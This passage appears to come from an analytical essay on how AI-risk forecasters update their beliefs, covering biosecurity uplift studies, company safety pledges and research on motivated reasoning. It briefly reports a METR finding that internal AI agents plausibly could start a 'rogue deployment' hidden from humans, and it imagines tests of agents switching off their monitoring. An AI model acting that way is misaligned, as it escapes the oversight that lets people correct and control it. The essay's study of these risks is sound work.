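There is less evidence about AI. In the 2023 collaboration, three worried participants said growing attention to AI had lowered their estimates. However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that a law on compulsory testing was not a crux for the median worried participant.

These answers don't necessarily conflict. The group already expected such a law, so its passage would have been little surprise, and the three people may have differed from the median. But a general change of mood moved them, and a list of cruxes can easily miss that kind of influence because it is hard to turn into a question with resolution criteria.

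### A condition that came true early

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had a much clearer condition. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

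Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

If the experts' conditional forecasts were a good guide to their future beliefs, their median should then have been about five times as high. A second survey gives indirect evidence of what forecasters believed later. In a project that began in August 2025, at least four months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that would kill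 at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%.

The two panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone failed to change their mind as they had said they would. Some forecasters may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided that good advice about experiments matters less than hands-on laboratory skill. That objection would be reasonable, but more convincing from someone who had raised it before the model did well.

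Confidence in safeguards could be another reason. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A forecaster who had become more optimistic about such measures could stay near 0.3% without being inconsistent.

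### Asking the same people before and after

Parry and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether evidence about AI changes estimates of risk. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use several language models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. They had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

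Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted them and said how different results would affect their estimates of outbreak risk. These were the predictions and the actual success rates:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned that AI had made no statistically significant difference and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

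The direction of the change makes sense, because AI had helped much less than most people expected. The size is roughly what the forecasters' earlier answers implied. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded in a trial, and 1.3% if 50% did. But the medians could be similar even if many people changed their estimates too much or too little. A stricter test would compare the change each person said they would make with the change they made.

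There is also reason to doubt that surprise caused the change. Six of the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If surprise were the cause, the best predictors should have lowered their estimates less often. But 15 people are too few to be sure, and even they may have expected AI to help more than it did.

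The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions and three months of other news. Their estimates of outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues think both the trial results and the other forecasts may have contributed to this consensus.

Forecasters changed their minds more on questions more closely related to the evidence. Their forecasts that novices could complete the longer process of making a live virus fell more than their forecasts of an outbreak. This is reasonable, since an outbreak also requires someone to release a virus and the virus to spread.

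The forecasters in the survey said how future results would change their estimates, so we can check later whether they do. If a future trial finds that 25% of novices succeed with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk should rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They don't expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI is 7% if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone does so in 2030.

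### Does surprise about progress change views of risk?

AI's abilities have often surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 2022 tournament's questions about four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and domain experts 8.6%.

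Someone who was undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore have moved towards the experts' view. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). But the result is much weaker evidence about extinction. A superforecaster could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and still think it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

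That analysis scored old forecasts without collecting new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in its *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey, repeats some questions. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how much they expected AI to affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.

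According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

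Expectations of AI's impact rose, and they rose more among superforecasters, the group that had underestimated progress more in 2022. But the impact could be good or bad. Someone who raises their rating of AI from the level of electricity towards that of agriculture may be more hopeful, more frightened or both.

The next round included direct questions about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

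These answers imply that surprise about progress should change views of risk. Suppose an expert holds both median estimates and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, ignoring anything in between. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6%. If new models convince her that rapid progress is 80% likely, her estimate should rise to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4%. Asking the same people again would show whether their estimates change in this way. The survey should also ask how likely they think each scenario is, because a panellist could become much more worried without changing either conditional forecast.

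### The METR question in 2026

The deadline for resolving the METR question, one of the strongest cruxes from 2023, is the end of 2030. METR has since examined the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that these companies were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing.

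That is close to what the worried participants feared, but it doesn't meet the question's criteria, so on this evidence the question is still open. A small deployment that nobody has noticed may not be able to copy itself to new machines, pay for them and survive a determined attempt to shut it down. "Plausibly" is also weaker than a finding that models can do these things.

People with an update condition shouldn't wait for the deadline, however. Suppose that METR's 2026 report raised the probability that Yael, the worried participant paired with Blake, gives the finding from 31.5% to 60%. If nothing else changed, her conditional forecasts from 2023 imply that her estimate of the risk should already be

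0.6 × 30.5 + 0.4 × 19.4 = 26.1%,

up from 22.9%. Blake, the sceptic, would rise only from 0.20% to 0.21% after the same change. If Yael says in 2026 that she sees no reason to move until the question resolves, she is ignoring evidence that her own numbers make relevant.

### Company thresholds are promises to act

AI companies also publish conditions in advance, usually a dangerous ability and the safeguards it will require. These conditions are about what a company will do rather than what it believes, so a company can become more worried about AI and still drop a promise because keeping it has become too expensive.

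Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The change shows that the pledge depended on what competitors were doing, and a better pledge would have included that condition from the start. It isn't evidence that Anthropic had come to think AI less dangerous.

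On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold OpenAI had set in its own Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers.

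OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to say that Astra fell short of the threshold, so the announcement counts in its favour. It is harder to tell whether the company kept its promise. The 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, both during development and before release, but it doesn't forbid release. OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a critic could agree with the company on every fact and still disagree about whether it kept its promise.

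### What could make a condition bind?

Checking whether people changed their minds requires at least a dated record of each person's forecasts, since Tetlock found that experts remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change just because different people answered, so it tracks named forecasters. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

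The record should also include each question's exact wording. After the Forecasting Research Institute published early results from its expert panel, a critic found a mistake in how it had presented one of the questions, and the institute corrected its report. If the original wording is lost, nobody can tell whether a person broke a promise or answered a different question.

Someone independent should decide whether the condition has been met. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released. People who had expected an early restriction could fairly say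 they were almost right. An adjudicator can apply the written rule and still record the near miss, and researchers can ask how the near miss changed people's views.

Researchers should also set the date of the second interview at the start. Otherwise they may return only to people who seem to have broken their word, or wait until everyone has found an explanation. They could then calculate, as Tetlock did, how much of the promised change took place. If a woman said a finding would raise her estimate from 20% to 35%, and it is 24% afterwards, she has moved 4 of the 15 points, or about 27% of the promised change.

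That figure would be unfair if other news had reassured her in the meantime. Researchers could account for this by re-interviewing everyone on the same day but telling only a randomly chosen half the result beforehand. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the result itself. This works for an unpublished laboratory trial, but not for an event everyone has heard about.

Before showing the woman her old answers, the researchers should ask what she now believes and why. An objection she recorded at the start deserves more weight as an explanation for the shortfall than one she has just thought of. A new objection may still be correct, so the researchers should have her explain the difference rather than force her to adopt the promised number. Paying her to move as promised would be counterproductive, because she could collect the money by reporting 35% while still believing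 24%.

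## How does motivated reasoning distort the answers?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered partly by the conclusion a person wants to reach, not only by accuracy. It may explain why a stakeholder who said a piece of evidence would shift her estimate by 15 points shifts it by only four. But she may also have heard other news in the meantime or misjudged what her view depends on. These other explanations make motivated reasoning much harder to prove than to suspect in an opponent.

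### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes wanting an accurate conclusion from wanting a particular one. Both motives affect which memories and rules of thumb a person uses. People who want accuracy choose the methods they think most reliable. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, and still feel that she has looked at the evidence fairly.

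Kunda argues that people try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they manage it. Strong arguments often force them to accept bad news. But they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have argued the other side if they had wanted a different conclusion. If this is right, motivated reasoning should distort answers most where the evidence is thin enough to support several respectable cases, as it is for forecasts of AI risk in 2100.

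Critics argued in the 1970s that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, rather than because they want them to be true. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism of the earlier research, and it also applies to several of the best-known experiments.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper selected 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half of them in favour. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. They saw the result of a study first, and then its methods and some criticisms. At each stage they rated how far their opinion had changed, from −8 (against the death penalty) to 8 (in favour):

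| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result: it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result: it does not | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms of the study finding that it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms of the study finding that it does not | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups of students shifted towards the evidence when they saw only the results. Once they had details to dispute, each group reported moving further towards its own side, even after reading the study that contradicted it. Each group also found the study it agreed with more convincing.

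The experiment had no control group, because everyone read both studies. The students also reported how their own opinions had changed, and Graham and Coppock's polling experiments suggest that people answer such questions by restating what they think. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tried to address the lack of a control group. They repeated the original procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern, with supporters reporting a change of +2.6 and opponents −3.1. But when they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

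Others had already found the effect less general than its fame suggests. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's views strongly influenced how they judged essays on controversial subjects, and that people *reported* becoming more extreme about the death penalty. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that moderate people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. In other cases, previously neutral people were just forming a moderate opinion.

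Guess and Coppock also ran a harder test in June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. They randomly gave 2,122 Americans invented evidence for gun control, invented evidence against it, or no evidence. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of gun control shifted their views in the opposite direction from the evidence they read. The researchers acknowledge that a few people could still have done so. The published article's *Errata* lists eight corrections, including some to participant counts, but none changes a conclusion.

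People judge evidence they dislike more harshly, but it rarely strengthens their original view. A sceptic about AI may call an evaluator's report shoddy and still become slightly more worried about AI after reading it. Researchers should therefore record his new forecast as well as his complaints.

### More proof for bad news

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert, who explains that the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who wanted it to turn green waited longer before accepting that it wouldn't.

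According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask themselves "Can I believe this?" about claims they welcome and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. Almost any claim passes the first test, because there is usually some evidence or argument for it.

The honest explanation is hard to exclude here too. Suppose a student thinks that 5% of people have the deficiency, and that the test is wrong 10% of the time. After a bad result, her chance of having it is

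0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%,

so the result is probably a false alarm. After a good result, her chance is only 0.6%. Someone with no wishes at all would look again at the bad result and accept the good one.

### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. In one version, it showed what happened to patients with a rash:

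| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" gave people a table of made-up results from a skin cream trial. Of those who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream could still seem to work, because the largest number in the table was the count of users who got better. Another version presented the same numbers as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people interpreted the skin cream results more accurately. On guns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the political gap was widest among them.

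Studies have not consistently supported the popular argument that clever people are the most biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that AI experts' mathematical ability makes them especially good at fooling themselves, or that it protects them from doing so.

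### Two honest people and one report

Mira and Tom both see a 20% chance that a new AI model has a certain dangerous ability. The company that built it then publicly reports that its tests found no sign of the ability.

Mira trusts the company's testers. She thinks there was a 90% chance of such a report if the model was safe and a 30% chance if it was dangerous. Tom remembers other companies that made a show of reassurance when they had something to hide. He thinks there was a 30% chance of the report if the model was safe and a 60% chance if it was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, they should now believe:

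- Mira: 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 8%
- Tom: 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

Two people started with the same estimate, read the same report, reasoned correctly and had no preferred answer, but they still ended up 25 points apart.

A third person, Lena, also starts at 20%. She would trust the testers as much as Mira does if she hadn't publicly predicted that this model would be dangerous. When the report comes out, she finds reasons to distrust the company and also ends up at 33%. A researcher who sees only their beliefs before and after the report can't tell Lena from Tom. Asking all three beforehand how far they trust the company would reveal Lena's motivated reasoning if her distrust began only when the report came out, but not if her wish to be right had been shaping her trust for years.

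Druckman and McGrath (2019) raised this problem about research on climate change. A person who dismisses a scientific report may be protecting his politics, or he may sincerely want the truth and trust other sources more. A messenger he trusts could persuade him if he wants the truth, but if he is protecting his politics, he would probably find a reason to distrust that messenger too.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made a related criticism of the usual experiments, in which researchers randomly give people information that favours one party or the other and compare how they judge it. Switching the party changes both how welcome the information is and how well it fits people's earlier beliefs. The gun-control version of Kahan's table has this weakness. Someone who is already fairly sure that handgun bans reduce crime has a reason to recheck the arithmetic when a table seems to show otherwise,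 whatever she wants to be true.

### Designs that isolate the wish

The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions on political subjects and had them give an estimate that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

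Since a participant saw a 50% chance that the true answer was higher, she should have expected the honest source and the liar each to say "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gave her no information about whether the source was honest, however strong her beliefs were. Participants still trusted messages more when they suited their party. Earlier beliefs can't easily explain that, so this result is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the death penalty experiment.

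The same design would work for AI. Researchers could ask stakeholders to estimate, for example, how many of 100 AI agents tried to switch off their monitoring in an unpublished test. It would be less obvious which message each person would want to hear. A worried researcher might prefer "lower", because she would rather live in a safe world, or "higher", because it would prove her right. The answers would help show which wish is stronger.

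Another approach is to assign the motive at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) did this by having people play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same file and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing plaintiffs predicted larger awards than those playing defendants. The gap was more than twice as large when people learned their role before reading the file as when they learned it afterwards. The bias seems to arise mainly while people take in the evidence, so it is better to record a stakeholder's view of a test before they have a side to defend.

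### Is one side more stubborn?

Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives resist evidence more than liberals, both sides resist it equally, or people at the political extremes resist it most. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought supporters of all three views together. They listed 44 ways earlier researchers had measured rigidity. The only measure left after everyone's objections was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

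The collaborators took unusual care to control for trust, the problem that separated Mira and Tom. They surveyed 2,012 people to find sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and pairs of political claims that were fair to both sides. In one pair, the first claim was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated a claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, read university research supporting it, and rated it again.

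| | Study 1 (2,455 people) | Study 2 (3,726 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the evidence, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average move towards the evidence, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Moved towards the evidence, depending on topic | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Moved away from it, depending on topic | 18–25% | 11–17% |

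Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, so these differences are tiny. Bowes and colleagues give a figure of only about 0.05 for both studies together. It is probably lower because most of the liberals were in the second study, where everyone moved less. More extreme people also moved less, but only by about one to one and a half points for each standard deviation of extremity. Some individuals consistently moved further than others, but their politics barely predicted which ones.

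The collaborators agreed on these numbers but still disagreed about what they meant. Those who thought conservatives were more rigid could cite the consistency of the difference, while those who thought the sides were equal could cite its small size. The collaborators had chosen not to set in advance how large a difference would count, so the results couldn't show how far anyone should change their mind, as with the two theories of consciousness.

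The studies measured how far people changed their views, but not how far they should have. A person who shifts 18 points after reading one sentence of research could be too stubborn or too gullible. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging claims about politics. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt anyone who says that only the other camp ignores evidence. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) likewise found no sign that motivated reasoning was unique to conservatives.

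### Where the bias enters a crux question

A person who doesn't want to change her mind can name evidence that is very unlikely to appear. A sceptic might say he would worry if AI killed a million people by 2030, and a worried researcher might say she would relax if someone proved mathematically that no AI could ever escape human control. Both could be sincere, so the interviewer should ask how likely the evidence would be to appear if the person were wrong. If the sceptic sees only a 1% chance of a million deaths by 2030 even in a world heading for catastrophe in 2090, he has picked a test that his view would almost certainly pass even if it were wrong. The interviewer can then ask him for the most likely event of the next three years that would raise his estimate by even a tenth.

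It is harder to tell when someone has set the bar too high, since people with different starting points need different amounts of evidence. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach 5%. A worried person who starts at 20% can fall to 5% on evidence only about five times as likely if there is no danger as if there is. If the sceptic demands ten times as much proof as the worried person, that alone is no sign of bias. Applying different standards to equally surprising results would suggest bias more strongly, for instance if he demanded three independent replications of an alarming finding but accepted a reassuring one from a press release.

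People can also decide afterwards that the criteria were never met, or that the test was bad. The students in the death penalty experiment graded each study after they knew its result. A crux study could reverse the order by having both sides grade the design of a test before anyone runs it. If the losing side then lowers its grade, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because a very surprising result is some evidence that a test went wrong. The student's bad result on the paper strip, for example, was probably a false alarm.

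Finally, people may tailor their answers to an audience. A campaigner may say that no finding would reassure her because she doesn't want a company to quote her in an announcement. A company scientist may leave out the internal test result that worries him most. A sceptic who wants to appear open-minded may promise to change his mind without expecting to do so.

### Self-deception and strategy

These last three people know they are slanting their answers, but Lena, who talked herself into distrusting the company, doesn't. Kahan explains the difference in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* using the example of students who wanted to feel solidarity with their colleges. That wish distorted what they saw, but they never treated it as a reason for seeing things that way and didn't know it was affecting them.

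Kahan adds that "motivated" only describes a process. To explain someone's belief, one also has to identify the need or goal that steers the process, and how it does so. The charge "He only says that because he works for an AI company" identifies neither. A better version would name the evidence he gave too little weight and give some reason to think he would have weighed it differently in another job.

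If people answer strategically, their answers should change when the audience or the payment changes. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between what Democrats and Republicans said about political facts. Many apparently knew more than they had been willing to say. In a crux study, researchers could ask each person similar questions under their own name, anonymously, and with payment for accuracy on events that resolve soon. If the answers differ, audience pressure is a likely cause.

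If a stakeholder's public and private answers agree, she is probably sincere, but she may still be deceiving herself. Someone who has fooled herself will give the same answer in private and will even bet on it. The experiments with payment therefore can't settle most accusations of motivated reasoning, though they can screen out answers given only for show.

### Who has a reason to believe what?

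Staff at AI companies have salaries, shares and careers that depend on AI development continuing, which gives them a reason to underestimate the danger. But a company can also gain from describing its product as almost frighteningly powerful, because that impresses investors and may invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The most convenient belief for its staff is therefore that AI is extremely powerful and that their own company can control it.

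People who work on AI safety depend on grants and jobs that would be harder to justify if the danger were small. Some also get their identity and friends from the work. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to prevent a catastrophe would find it painful to learn that none was coming. But she also has strong reasons to hope she is wrong, since the catastrophe would kill her too. So her most convenient belief is that the danger is real and that research like hers can reduce it.

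Sceptics have reputations to protect. Superforecasters are known for sober judgement and may fear looking gullible. An academic who has spent ten years calling AI risk a distraction would have to take that back in public. Researchers who study other problems also compete with AI safety for money and attention. Sceptics run little risk of embarrassment if they are wrong about extinction, because nobody would survive to point out the mistake. Worried people can similarly avoid admitting error in the short term, since they can always say that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

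None of this shows that anyone's belief is biased, because people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to go into safety work, and someone who thinks it is safe is more likely to help build it. Employer and opinion would therefore be strongly associated even if salaries didn't influence forecasts.

The main studies of disagreement among AI stakeholders contain no direct evidence about motivated reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues mention "non-epistemic factors" as one possible reason why their 22 participants converged so little, citing Kunda among others, but they didn't test for these factors. Field's survey and Koçak and colleagues' podcast analysis recorded what people believed, but neither changed nor measured what they stood to gain. The accusation of motivated reasoning remains unproven against companies, safety researchers and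 sceptics.

Researchers could test whether a job or grant changes people's forecasts by surveying everyone who applies for a safety grant or a job at an AI company, then asking them again two years later. Applicants who barely succeeded should resemble those who barely failed, so if their forecasts later differ, the job or grant probably caused the difference. That still might not be motivated reasoning, because the successful applicants would also have learned things at work that the others could not have learned. Asking both groups about a subject on which neither had learned anything new would help separate the two explanations.

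### Which remedies work?

Paying people for accuracy reduces only some biases. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who had more reason to be accurate relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In other experiments, incentives or appeals to be accurate made no difference, because people can't use a better method unless they have one and recognise it as better. Wanting to be accurate can make judgments worse if it leads people to think longer and take irrelevant details more seriously. Nobody can use a scoring rule to pay forecasters soon for predictions about 2100, either.

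In Tetlock's simulated murder trial, the order of the evidence had less influence on people who were told before seeing it that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling people afterwards had no effect. A stakeholder should therefore learn before an evaluator's report comes out that she will have to explain her response to it.

*Considering the opposite* has better support than general appeals to fairness. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the death penalty studies and asked some people to be as objective as possible, which didn't help. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This removed the bias in their ratings. An equivalent question is easy to add to a crux: "If the same evaluators had used the same test and found the opposite, would you have accepted it?"

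Asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work is another sensible-sounding remedy, but it failed when retested. An earlier experiment had suggested that it makes people more moderate because they discover how little they know. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, in which none of the main effects was statistically significant. Asking stakeholders to explain exactly how AI would or wouldn't cause a catastrophe may clarify their cruxes, but there is little reason to expect it to make them less extreme.

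Anonymity protects people from their employers, funders and followers, so it should reduce strategic answers. But it also removes the need to justify oneself, and having to do so helped in Tetlock's experiments. A compromise is to publish answers without names but have each person explain theirs to an interviewer. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability works best when people don't know what their audience thinks, because people who do know tend to say what the audience wants to hear. The interviewer should therefore keep her own view of AI to herself. She should also keep a private record of who said what, so that someone can ask the same people again.

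Having opponents predict a person's updates is the least tested of these ideas. Suppose a sceptic at 1% says that a certain finding would take him to 10%, while five worried participants predict on average that he would move only to 2%. If the finding appears and he moves to 3%, his own prediction was wrong by seven percentage points and his opponents' by one. Outsiders may predict better than the person himself, since Epley and Dunning (2000) found that students overestimated how likely they were to buy a flower for charity but were more realistic about their classmates. But political opponents may be too cynical about each other, so researchers would have to score many such predictions before relying on them.

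Even if the opponents usually won, the sceptic's mistake could be due to poor self-knowledge. A wish to be right becomes a much better explanation if, like Tetlock's experts, he is more likely to update his beliefs as he said he would when a finding supports him than when it doesn't.
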